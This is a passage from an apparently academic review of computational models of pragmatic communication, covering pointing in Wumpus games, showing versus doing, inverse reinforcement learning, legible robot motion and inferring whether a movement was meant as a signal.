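3. She works out how much a signal *u* would improve matters by changing his belief from *h* to *h*′. This is the Smithian value of information: *SVI*(*u*) = *V*(*h*′ | *g*) − *V*(*h* | *g*).
4. She tends to choose signals with a higher value, following the same softmax rule as an RSA speaker: *P*_Sig(*u* | *g*) ∝ exp(α × [*SVI*(*u*) − *C*(*u*)]). Jiang and colleagues set the cost *C* of pointing to zero.
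5. The hunter reasons backwards from the signal: *h*′(*s*) ∝ *P*_Sig(*u* | *s*) × *h*(*s*).

The last step assumes that the guide knows the true state *s*. If she did not, the hunter would also have to average over what she might believe. Jiang and colleagues give a formula for this but do not use it in their experiments.

These steps can produce the invented figures of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. To keep the example small, suppose that the hunter at (0,1) has to shoot at once. Without a signal, he shoots up half the time and right half the time. Suppose also that a pointing gesture would make him shoot up, and that silence would leave those odds unchanged.

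| Wumpus at | Average reward without a point | Reward after a point | Value of pointing | Probability of pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2), above him | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 |
| (1,1), to his right | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0.2 |
| (2,0), far corner | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.5 |

The probabilities in the last column come from comparing pointing with silence, which has a value of zero, when α is 0.014. If the hunter uses them as his likelihoods, he becomes 74 per cent sure that the Wumpus is above him and shoots up, as the guide expected.

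But the guide and hunter could just as well have settled on the opposite reading. If she had expected him to shoot right when she pointed, the same calculation would have given 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and he would have shot right. The sexton's lanterns have the same problem. RSA avoids it by starting from literal meanings, and the pointing model needs something to start from too.

The 2021 model starts with a literal hunter, who treats the guide's pointing as though he had made the same observation again. The guide reasons about this literal hunter, and a pragmatic hunter reasons about the guide. This reasoning helps with false alarms. If the Wumpus is in the far corner, pointing at the stench at (0,1) would make a literal hunter more confident in the wrong tiles, so the guide would rather not point. When the guide does point, a pragmatic hunter can therefore take it to mean that the stench is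 genuine.

It does not settle whether to shoot up or right in the simplified example, because a repeated stench leaves the two tiles equally likely to hold the Wumpus. The tiles are not quite equivalent in the full game, since the hunter can smell a Wumpus at (1,1) from two tiles but a Wumpus at (0,2) from only one. The guide might be able to use that difference in his next action. Jiang and colleagues report only average rewards, so it is unclear how often their agents broke such ties.

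### Relevance as a starting point

Jiang notes that a literal starting point does not work for every signal. A shout of "Ahh!" does not repeat an observation and has no literal meaning, yet people often understand it. The later model therefore starts from relevance, which it defines as the difference between the best the hunter could do and what he is about to do, both judged by the guide's belief:

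*Rel*(*h* | *g*) = maxₐ *EU*(*a* | *g*) − *EU*(*a*(*h*) | *g*)

This is the most the guide could help by sharing everything she knows. If the hunter is already about to do the right thing, the relevance is zero, even if she knows much that he doesn't. The relevance of a particular signal is the part of this maximum improvement that the signal achieves, calculated in the same way as the Smithian value of information.

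A shout can then break the tie. Suppose that the hunter at (0,1) is about to shoot right and that each step loses him 5 points. If the Wumpus is above him, the guide's knowledge is worth 200 points, the difference between a miss and a hit. If it is in the far corner, her knowledge is worth 190, because he would have to walk two steps first. If it is to his right, her knowledge is worth nothing. A sensible guide will almost always shout in the first two cases, but in the last she has no reason to prefer shouting to silence, so suppose she shouts half the time. When he hears her, he learns roughly that he should not shoot right, because his estimate for the tile above rises from 0.46 to about 0.60 and his estimate for the tile on his right falls to about 0.30.

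This explains how the same gesture can mean different things to different people. In Jiang's example, an adult points at a dress. A child has no use for knowing that the dress is polyester, so the adult is more likely to be asking whether the child wants it. A fashion designer might well be interested in the fabric, so the same gesture could be about the polyester.

### The bad-news paradox

The guide has to judge the hunter's actions by her own belief because his belief can make useful news look harmful. Jiang calls this the bad-news paradox. Suppose the hunter is 90 per cent sure that there is prey in front of him, and that a shot gains 100 points if he is right and loses 100 if he is wrong. He expects shooting to earn him 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points. The guide knows there is no prey there. If she tells him, he will not shoot and will expect 0 points. The news lowers his expected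 score by 80 points, so a guide who wanted to raise that score would never tell him.

She believes that he was about to lose 100 points and will now lose none. The news is therefore worth 100 points, so she should tell him.

The paradox arises only when someone takes a single message and subtracts what the hunter expected before it from what he expects after it. It does not show that the textbook value of information is wrong. That value measures what information is worth to an agent before he knows what it will be, so it averages over the possible messages. The hunter thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the guide will confirm the prey, in which case he can expect 100, and a 10 per cent chance that she will tell him there is none, in which case he can expect 0. The average is 90, compared with 80 if he doesn't ask, so asking is worth 10 points. The textbook value can never be negative,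 because he is always free to ignore what he hears.

Once the hunter has heard the news, he can see that his earlier plan would have lost 100 points, so his new belief gives the news the same value as the guide's belief does. The two values differ when a signal misleads him. If she points at a false alarm and he takes it as confirmation, he will think himself better off, while she can see that he is about to waste his arrow. Only her belief gives that signal a negative value, and so a reason not to send it.

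### Why pointing is not in the observation space

A POMDP includes an observation space, which lists everything the agent might observe. The hunter's contains two items, a stench and nothing. Jiang and colleagues exclude pointing because they regard it as a communicative act, not an observation of the physical world. They mean that although the hunter sees the guide point, he should calculate the gesture's likelihood differently from a physical observation's.

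Since the update has the same form in both cases, an engineer who already had the guide's probabilities could add "point" to the list of observations, and the hunter would reach the same belief.

But the numbers would be hard to supply in advance. In a POMDP, the probability of an observation depends on the state of the world and on what the agent has just done. The probability that the guide will point also depends on what the hunter believes. When the Wumpus is above him, she has reason to point if he is about to shoot right, but not if he is already about to shoot up. A fixed table of likelihoods for the three states could not reflect this difference, so the engineer would have to make the hunter's belief part of the state, as some models of several interacting agents do. That agent would still have to represent what the guide thinks he will do, so it would do much of the reasoning that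 Jiang and colleagues put in a separate step.

### The 2021 simulation

Jiang and colleagues compared three hunters. The first ignored the guide, and the second interpreted her points with the Smithian model. The third, the "double observation" hunter, also ignored her intentions but received an additional observation whenever she pointed at one. They included him to check whether pointing helps only because it supplies more information.

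They also varied the number of points deducted for each step, using 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They expected the guide to help most when the deduction was moderate. When it is small, the hunter can walk around and collect observations for himself, and when it is large, they expected him to shoot in a rush without considering his observations. Each hunter played 100 games at each deduction, for 1,500 games in all.

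The Smithian hunter earned the most overall. Both the type of hunter (F(2, 1485) = 9.602, p < 0.001) and the cost of moving (F(4, 1485) = 19.535, p < 0.001) had statistically significant effects on reward. The Smithian hunter also earned significantly more than the double-observation hunter (F(1, 998) = 8.875, p = 0.009 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect of hunter type was small compared with that of luck. The reported statistics imply that hunter type accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in reward between games with the same moving cost.

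Jiang and colleagues also conclude that the advantage disappears when the task is too easy or too hard. Their evidence is that the type of hunter had no significant effect at a cost of 1 (p = 0.850) or 9 (p = 0.796). To show that the effect was smaller at those costs than at the others, they would need a significant interaction between the type of hunter and the cost, and the interaction was not significant (F(8, 1485) = 1.035, p = 0.407). The results are compatible with an advantage at every cost that is too modest to detect in 100 games. If hunters hit the Wumpus four times in five, for instance, chance would typically produce a difference of about 11 points between two averages of 100 games each.

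The explanation for the games with high moving penalties is doubtful too. Under the published rules, a hunter who has smelled one stench at (0,1) loses about 8 points on average if he shoots immediately. If he walks to (1,0), smells the air there and acts on the result, he gains about 30 points on average, even with a penalty of 9 points per step. He therefore has no reason to rush, and a guide who could save him the walk should help more when the penalty is higher. The simulated hunters planned with an approximate method, so they may not have played this well. In the dissertation, Jiang reports the same data and predicts an improvement at every moving penalty, but still describes its disappearance at the extremes as expected.

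### The 2022 simulations

The follow-up experiments give stronger evidence. The first used a full three-by-three grid with six possible locations for the Wumpus. The hunter could move and shoot in all four directions, and he lost 5 points for each step and 100 for walking into the Wumpus. The experimenters varied the accuracy of the hunter's nose instead of the penalty for moving. At an accuracy of 0.7, he smelled a stench next to the Wumpus with probability 0.7 and elsewhere with probability 0.3. Each of the three types of hunter again played 100 games at each of seven accuracy levels between 0.7 and 1.

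The hunter who used the relevance model earned more than the others overall (F(2, 2079) = 141.926, p < 0.001) and more than the double-observation hunter in a direct comparison (F(1, 1398) = 109.882, p < 0.001). The type of hunter now accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation between games with the same accuracy. The interaction between hunter type and accuracy was also significant (F(12, 2079) = 16.303, p < 0.001), so these data do support a claim about when pointing helps. The relevance model's advantage was greatest when the hunter's own observations were poor.

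The second experiment overloaded the gesture further by adding a gold bar that produces glitter on neighbouring tiles. The Wumpus and the gold occupied two of three possible tiles, and picking up the gold earned 100 points. A hunter could now observe a stench, a glitter, both or neither. If he observed both, the guide's point did not specify which one she meant. The relevance model again performed best (F(2, 2079) = 41.732, p < 0.001). It also outperformed double observation (F(1, 1398) = 21.163, p < 0.001), though by less than in the larger map without gold.

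Jiang concludes that agents can interpret overloaded signals without a codebook or extensive training, because they work out what is relevant from their current task. The agents in these experiments did so after only one round of reasoning about each other. Jiang suggests that further rounds may not be worth the extra computation.

### What the control does not rule out

The double-observation hunter shows that the benefit does not come from smelling the same thing twice. It does not show that the benefit comes from recognising the guide's intention, because the control gives both hunters an extra input but not the same amount of information. The guide knows where the Wumpus is and uses that knowledge to decide whether to point, so her pointing can separate two tiles that smell identical. A second sniff comes from the same unreliable nose in the same place, and it adds nothing when the nose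 is perfectly accurate.

The comparison would be fairer if either study had included a hunter who tallied how often the guide points in each situation, without thinking about why she points. With enough experience, he might do as well as the Smithian hunter, at least in a small game where the same situations recur. To test whether the Smithian hunter copes better with unfamiliar situations, the experimenters would have to change the map or the task after the tallying hunter had finished learning.

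It was also unusually easy for the agents to understand each other. The guide knew exactly what the hunter had smelled and what he believed at the start, so she could calculate his belief without error. Both agents used the same model, and each correctly assumed that the other did. They may have had no codebook, but their shared procedure for working out what every signal meant served much the same purpose. A hunter who expected a different kind of guide could have misread her, and the simulations did not test how badly he would do.

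In a later simulation from the dissertation, Jiang no longer assumes that the helper knows what the player believes. The player walks towards one of four possible goals, which may be the wrong one, and the helper has to infer from his movements where he thinks he is going. She can point only once, in a single direction, whenever she chooses. On three of the four maps, pairs who used the relevance model earned more than pairs who used either of two simpler rules. On the fourth map, which was designed to favour one of the simpler rules, they earned an average of 16.67 points, compared with 19.49 for pairs who used that rule. Here too, the player and the helper in each pair used the same model.

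### Human guides and human players

The Wumpus simulations had no human participants. The group tested its account of the guide on people in *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation*, where a helper can reveal one of three hidden monsters to a player before the player sets off. The player earns 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each step and 100 for each monster he walks into.

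For example, suppose a player is two steps from the goal and has two equally short routes, only one of which has a monster on it. He doesn't know this, so he is equally likely to take either. The helper therefore expects him to end up with −2 or 98 points, an average of 48. If she reveals the monster, he will take the other route and get 98, so pointing at it has a relevance of 50. Pointing at a monster that is on neither route has a relevance of zero, although it would tell him just as much about where the monsters are.

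In the first experiment, 20 students helped a computer-controlled player on 14 maps and their mirror images. The correlation between the model's predictions and how often the students chose each monster was about 0.70. The students pointed at monsters that were off every shortest path in only 3.9 per cent of trials. On maps where one monster was especially relevant, they chose it 80.7 per cent of the time.

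The most informative maps had one monster "blocking" another, so that every shortest path through the blocked monster also went through the blocking one. Both monsters were in the way, but a player who learned only about the blocked one could still run into the blocking one. A helper who picked any monster on the player's likely route would have had no reason to prefer one to the other, but participants chose the more relevant, blocking monster in 80 per cent of trials and the blocked one in about 17 per cent. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023 and has since superseded, chose the blocked monster in 75 per cent of such cases.

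In another experiment, 20 students played the game with a computer helper. They earned 54.6 points on average when the helper used the relevance model, compared with 42.9 when it always revealed the monster nearest the start. On the 18 maps where the two helpers chose different monsters, the averages were 59.1 and 40.2. The students also rated the relevance model as more helpful, though only by about half a point on a nine-point scale.

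These results support the model of how a helper chooses what to point at, but they provide little evidence about how a receiver works out what she means. In this game, a point always means that there is a monster on the tile. The computer-controlled player took it that way without considering why the helper had chosen that monster over the others, and the human players could do well without considering it either. A player who did consider it could learn more. For example, if a considerate helper reveals a monster slightly out of the player's way, there is probably nothing worse on the route he would otherwise take. Testing whether people draw that kind of conclusion from a point, as the Smithian hunter does, would require an experiment in which the gesture has no agreed meaning.

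## Actions that do a task and show it

In the Wumpus games, the guide's pointing only informed the hunter. Most of a partner's actions also have another purpose. When a hurried parent ties a child's shoes, the child can learn by watching even if the parent doesn't mean to teach. A parent who does want to teach ties them slowly, exaggerates some movements and repeats the important ones. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) attribute the difference to two kinds of planning. Instrumental planning aims to change the physical world, while belief-directed planning aims to change what an observer believes. The teaching parent does both at once, because the shoes still need tying.

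These actions also have a default interpretation, which pointing lacks. An observer can start from what the action would achieve if nobody were watching, much as an RSA listener starts from a word's literal meaning.

### From doing to showing

The model has four kinds of agent, and each after the first reasons about the one before it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small example. A robot watches a person walk somewhere and tries to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. Suppose that both routes are equally good for the person, and that the robot initially gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/2.

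The *instrumental planner* has a model of the world, *w*, and a set of rewards. For each action *a* in each state *s*, she calculates *Q*(*s*, *a*; *w*), the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and does her best afterwards. Her plan is a probability for each action:

π(*a* | *s*; *w*) = (1 − ε) × exp(α*Q*(*s*, *a*; *w*))/*Z* + ε/*n*

The first term is the softmax rule again, with *Z* making the probabilities add up to 1. The second term allows for a small chance, ε, that she picks at random among her *n* options. Apart from these random choices, she takes each route half the time if grass is allowed and always keeps to the pavement if it isn't.

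The *literal observer* sees her action and its result, the new state *s*′, and assumes that she is an instrumental planner:

*b*′(*w*) ∝ π(*a* | *s*; *w*) × *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*; *w*) × *b*(*w*)

He uses one likelihood for her choice and another for the physics. If she walks on the grass, he concludes that it is allowed, and if she takes the pavement, he lowers his probability that it is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. He needs some theory of mind because he has to attribute goals to her, but he reads her behaviour purely as evidence.

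The *belief-directed planner* knows how the literal observer will reason. She adds a bonus to the reward for each step:

total reward = ordinary reward + β × [*b*′(*w*) − *b*(*w*)]

Here *w* is the true state, so she gains whenever the observer's belief in the truth rises. If β is zero, she is an instrumental planner again. Ho and colleagues set β to 10 when they simulated teachers in their first experiment. At that value, if grass is allowed, walking on it earns her a 5-point bonus and taking the pavement loses her about 1.7 points, so she will choose the grass even if it is a slightly worse route.

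The *pragmatic observer* assumes she plans this way and uses her new plan as his likelihood. When she takes the pavement, he concludes that the grass is off limits, because otherwise she would have walked on it to show him that it was allowed.

Like the RSA speaker, the belief-directed planner does not meet Grice's definition, because her plan works even if the literal observer thinks she is just walking. Ho and colleagues discuss demonstrators who also signal that they are signalling, but concentrate on the simpler case in which they don't.

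### Doing and showing on a coloured grid

In the first experiment, 58 people recruited online moved a circle across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles were each either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward structures. Everyone played one round with each structure and knew which colours were safe. Half simply did the task. The experimenters told the other half that a partner would watch them, without seeing their points, and then play on a different grid, so the partner could not just copy the route. They also told this half that the partner's winnings would count towards the participant's own bonus.

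People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it visited more coloured tiles, and a greater variety of them, and went back over their own path. In an earlier report on the experiment, *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) counted an average of 1.38 revisited positions for people showing the task and 0.10 for people doing it.

The belief-directed model explained the moves of participants showing the task far better than the instrumental model did (χ²(87) = 391.60, p < 10⁻³⁹), but it gave no significant improvement for those only doing the task (χ²(87) = 100.78, p = 0.15). The participants showing the task were not just moving randomly, because the instrumental model could have accounted for that with a higher rate of random choices.

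A second group of participants each watched one of the 464 recorded demonstrations and then judged which colours were safe. The experimenters told some of them that their partner "knows that you are watching and is trying to show you" the answer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) first reported the results in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been trying to show the answer, and 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told about the partner's intention. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1), the first effect would raise accuracy to 86 per cent and the second to 82 per cent.

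The effect of the instruction bears most directly on Grice's idea because it isolates what the observer believes about the demonstrator. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and it did not detectably depend on whether the demonstrator had really been showing (p = 0.52 for the interaction). People may simply have watched more carefully once they heard that someone was trying to help them.

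### Jumps that fail and hands that are free

The second experiment tested whether demonstrators rely on observers to work out what they are trying to do. Eighty people crossed a grid with green "jumper" tiles, which could carry them over a dangerous tile worth −10 points. Strong jumpers worked three times in four, and weak ones once in four. The showers gained or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell if the jumpers were strong or weak. They jumped more often than the doers and took more risky jumps.

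A risky jump can be informative even when it fails. If an observer counts only outcomes, one failure favours weak jumpers by 3 to 1. But suppose a player would attempt that jump with probability 0.6 if the jumpers were strong and 0.1 if they were weak. Then the attempt itself favours strong jumpers by 6 to 1, so the attempt and the failure together favour strong jumpers by 2 to 1. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, demonstrators took extra risky jumps only if they expected observers to reason about intentions in this way.

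This time the belief-directed model also improved the fit for doers, but much less than for showers. Showing more than doubled observers' odds of a correct answer. Telling observers that the demonstrator was communicating made no detectable difference (p = 0.90), possibly because there were only two possible answers. The two experiments therefore provide much better evidence about how adults show things than about how they interpret demonstrations.

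Experiments with children provide stronger evidence about interpretation. In a 2012 study by Butler and Markman, which Ho and colleagues reanalyse, an adult who was tidying up let a wooden block touch some paperclips, and the clips stuck to it. The adult either dropped the block and said "Oops!", placed it there deliberately without addressing the child, or said "Look, watch this" before placing it. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds spent longer exploring them, and tried more often to pick up clips, if the adult had addressed them. Placing the block deliberately but silently had no more detectable effect than dropping it. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. The study separates intentional movement from communicative movement, which the tornado experiment by Bohn and Frank could not do.

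A 2013 study by Király, Csibra and Gergely is evidence that addressing a child does more than make the child pay attention. Infants watched an adult switch on a light with her head, either with her hands free or while holding a blanket with them. In every condition, she waited until the infant was attending. When she also looked at the infant and called the infant's name, infants copied the head movement more if her hands had been free than if they had been occupied. When she did not, there was no detectable difference. Extra attention alone should have increased copying whether or not her hands were free. A pragmatic observer would infer that the head matters if the adult chose it over her hands, and that only the light matters if she had no choice. Ho and colleagues' model reproduces this pattern, although they already knew the results when they set it up.

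### Machines that learn goals from behaviour

An algorithm that learns what a person wants by watching her usually acts as a literal observer. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the algorithm infers which rewards would make her behaviour sensible, and standard versions assume that she acts as she would if nobody were learning from her. This assumption suits a car that learns from ordinary drivers, who are not driving for its benefit, better than it suits a household robot whose owner knows it is watching.

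Such a learner can still benefit from teaching that it does not recognise, because good signals are often good evidence too. When Ho and colleagues trained a standard IRL algorithm on the coloured-grid demonstrations, it recovered the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports that demonstrations also suffer less than words when teacher and learner perceive the task differently, though they are less likely to convey nuance.

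*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as part of the problem. A person and a robot share the same rewards, but only the person knows what they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person should not simply do what would be best if she were alone, because she can improve the outcome for both by choosing actions that inform the robot.

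*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) combines this game with a psychological model of human choice. Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to pursue its users' objectives. In the paper's simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. The simulation compares two robots while keeping her actions the same, and on her second turn she waits. The literal robot assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

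Unlike Ho's demonstrator, this person gets no bonus for changing anyone's beliefs. She cares only about the meal, and informs the robot because it is more helpful when it knows the recipe. With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent under standard IRL. The advantage depended on her being fairly rational, and shrank to 29 per cent against 24 when her choices were very noisy. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the person under standard IRL ignored what the robot would infer. In the successful pair, the robot also had an exactly correct model of the person.

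*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extended the approach to larger cooking problems, and teaching again emerged from the solution without being programmed in. Neither study solves the problem of the sexton's lanterns. Fisac and colleagues note that a person with a red button and a blue one could just as well use the blue button to ask for red objects, though people tend to settle on the obvious pairing.

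### Robots that show their goals

A robot can also be the demonstrator. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion, which an observer would expect, from legible motion, which reveals its goal early, and show that the two can conflict. If a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two objects, the predictable path is the efficient one. The legible path, illustrated in Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to*, swings out further to the right so that an onlooker can tell sooner which object the robot will take. The planner finds such a path by maximising the probability that an observer will infer the true goal.

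People do much the same. In another experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, players could reach some goals by two routes, one of which could be mistaken for a route to a different goal. Players who were showing a partner where the reward was took the less ambiguous route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for players who were only collecting it.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggerating a robot's path made its goal clearer only while the path stayed reasonably close to what people expected. Beyond that, observers became confused and less confident about the goal. A literal observer would react this way, because a large detour makes no sense if the robot is only reaching for the object. An observer who understood that the robot was trying to show something might tolerate more exaggeration, but the planner is not designed to rely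 on that.

More recent systems learn legible behaviour instead of using hand-designed formulas. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, describe a reinforcement learning agent that is penalised for actions that would also suit other goals. As the penalty increased, its legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51 while its success rate fell from 99 to 87 per cent. A milder penalty gave a score of 0.44 and a success rate of 96 per cent. The score comes from a simulated observer with the same structure as the agent, which may inflate it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to robots that help a person with her own task. The robot's motion shows which goal it has inferred, so she can see whether it is right.

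*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) criticises early studies of legible motion for assuming that people stand still and give the robot their full attention, when pedestrians in a station are moving and often looking at their phones. According to *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), it is also unclear how motion compares with other channels for conveying the same intention.

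### Biscuits as messages

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that people use rewards and punishments to communicate with a learner. A reinforcement learner is instead built to maximise reward, so teaching a machine this way may be less simple than it looks. In their example, an owner wants her dog, Fido, to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flowers, and she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction.

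Fido will soon reach the house if he understands each biscuit as "that was the right step", but if he only wants biscuits, he does better by going back and forth along the path. Suppose the path has three steps, each biscuit is worth 1, and a reward loses a tenth of its value with every step he has to wait. Walking straight home earns him 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Alternating forward and backward steps forever, starting with a forward step, earns him 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.26. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. The owner could break it by rewarding Fido only when he gets home, or by punishing backward steps heavily enough.

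The cycle can be used to test what people intend. Teachers who think of rewards as incentives should avoid creating such cycles, or remove them once the learner starts repeating them. In three sets of experiments, participants trained virtual dogs and learning algorithms, and were strongly biased towards using feedback as a message.

Ho and colleagues contrast the reward maximiser with a learner that infers the behaviour the teacher has in mind. The second learner calculates how likely each piece of feedback would be if a given policy were the target, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Developers who later trained language models on human feedback usually had people compare pairs of outputs, then fitted a reward model on the assumption that people tend to pick the output they prefer. This method does not exactly match either learner. It treats the choice as evidence of a preference and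 does not model any attempt by the person to teach.

### When assuming a teacher makes things worse

A pragmatic learner draws stronger conclusions than a literal one from the same behaviour, which is a disadvantage if nobody was teaching. In Milli and Dragan's grass example, a pragmatic robot wrongly concludes that grass must be forbidden when a person who is just walking happens to take the pavement. A literal robot still gives grass a 1/3 chance of being allowed when a teacher deliberately keeps off it.

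The possible pairings of person and robot have a provable ranking in any game where the two share the same payoff. A teacher with a pragmatic robot does at least as well as a teacher with a literal robot, because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher. A teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as a doer with a literal robot, because teaching is by definition an improvement when the robot is literal. A doer with a literal robot does at least as well as a doer with a pragmatic robot, because the literal robot is the best response to a doer. So a robot that misreads a doer as a teacher leaves the pair no better off, and usually worse off, than one that misreads a teacher as a doer.

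Invented payoffs show what this does and does not imply. Suppose the robot can later take a short cut across the grass, which gains 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't. The pavement earns nothing. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot still expects to gain a third of a point from the short cut, so it always crosses. The pragmatic robot crosses only if she did. If grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are:

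| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 1 | 1.5 |
| Person is just walking | 1 | 0.75 |

The proof guarantees that the literal robot has the better worst case. But a designer cannot choose which kind of person the robot will meet, and in this example the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people are teaching. The theorem is a reason for caution, but it is not enough to decide which robot to build.

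Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the human demonstrations from the coloured-grid task, checking how often each identified the correct reward structure. The literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot had done better with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as the model assumed. Ho and colleagues' simulations with the same human demonstrations were more favourable to the pragmatic observer, but they measured the probability it gave to the right answer for each colour, not whether its best guess was right about all three.

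Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach does so. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people asked to show the task, while the literal model fitted better for 89.7 per cent of those asked just to do it. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. But 90 per cent would still have beaten the literal robot, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too.

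A more accurate model of people did not help either. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted the demonstrators' moves much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They point out that predicting what people do differs from inferring what they want, and construct a case in which the better predictor is worse at inference. Their case is somewhat artificial, because one goal occurs twice as often as the other although the learner assumes they are equally common, and the worse predictor has an error that happens to compensate. But the general point does not depend on these features. A model can gain accuracy from details that don't help identify the goal, such as how often people double back, and still be wrong about the few ambiguous moves that determine the inference.

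Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on how well people understand the robot. A simple, literal robot may be easier to understand and therefore easier to teach.

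## Deciding whether an observation was meant as a signal

Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot goes wrong when it treats someone who is just walking as a teacher. It cannot detect the mistake because it assumes from the start that the person is teaching. The RSA listener and the Smithian hunter likewise assume that their partner has sent them something to interpret. A receiver can instead infer from the observation itself whether anyone meant it as a signal.

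Suppose a woman on the far side of a workshop raises an open hand and moves it from side to side. She may be waving, or she may be doing something to the physical world, such as wiping a pane of glass. An observer can compare how probable the movement *m* would be if she were communicating (*C*) and if she had only a physical, or world-directed, goal (*W*):

*P*(*C* | *m*) = *P*(*m* | *C*) *P*(*C*) / [*P*(*m* | *C*) *P*(*C*) + *P*(*m* | *W*) *P*(*W*)]

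Suppose 5 per cent of a partner's movements are communicative, and she would make the observed movement 1 time in 20 if she were communicating and 1 time in 1,000 if she were pursuing a physical goal. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for communication and 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 for a physical goal. Communication accounts for about 72 per cent of the total, so she is probably waving, even though few of her movements are communicative.

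These figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to each of them.

| Situation | Prior | Likelihood if communicating | Likelihood if not | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hand moving in empty air | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 72% |
| Same movement in front of dirty glass | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| Strange twist of the arm | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Open hand in empty air, from someone who is often signalling | 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

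The strange twist of the arm doesn't help the observer decide whether it was meant as a signal, because people rarely twist their arms that way either to get something done or to send a message. The observer has reason to read an odd movement as a signal only if it is more probable as communication than as ordinary action.

### Ostensive cues

An older answer is that people mark their signals with ostensive cues, such as eye contact or calling someone's name. Humans may respond to some of these cues from birth and learn others as conventions. When someone walks towards you waving, her eye contact shows that she wants to communicate, and because you are familiar with waving, you know that the signal is the wave and not the walking.

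But people also recognise signals without such cues. An article in The Psychologist describes tilting a cup to ask for more coffee. The tilt has to reveal both that the drinker is asking for something and what he wants. Eye gaze and body language usually help, but according to the article, they may not be necessary.

They are not always sufficient either. *I Know You Know I'm Signaling* (Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues, 2021) describes an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which a waitress scratches her face with her middle finger while talking to the main characters. She makes eye contact, and the finger is a familiar insult, yet the friends argue afterwards about whether she just had an itch.

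The observer can include ostensive cues as further evidence when he compares likelihoods. Suppose eye contact is four times as common when the woman in the workshop is communicating as when she is not. Eye contact alone would raise the probability that she is communicating from 5 to 17 per cent. If she also moved her open hand in empty air, the probability would rise to 91 per cent, if the two cues are otherwise independent. The observer needs no special rule for eye contact, and he can still discount it when she has an obvious reason to look his way.

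### Movements that physical goals do not explain

Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, tested this kind of inference in seven studies. They predicted that people would see a movement as communicative if it was "rare", meaning uncommon among the movements people make when acting on the physical world. A thumbs-up is rare in this sense. An inefficient movement is not necessarily rare, because people pursuing physical goals often take inefficient routes when they make mistakes, run errands on the way or walk around obstacles that an observer cannot see.

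In the first study, 30 Americans watched videos of a dot moving across a green background. The dot represented an anthropologist on an island, who was either going about her work or walking in a prearranged pattern to send a message to a helicopter. Participants rated each of 23 paths from 1 (definitely not communicating) to 7 (definitely communicating). Royka and colleagues approximated a path's rarity by comparing its length *d* with the shortest distance *d*\* between its ends:

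*r* = 1 − *d*\*/*d*

A straight walk scores 0, a walk twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and a walk that ends where it began scores 1. The correlation between rarity and the average ratings was 0.80, and 0.87 in a repeat of the study with new participants.

In the second study, each additional repetition of the dot's path raised ratings by about 1.4 points. The dot either moved along a simple path once, retraced it to the start, or retraced it and then went out and back again. All three versions covered the same total distance.

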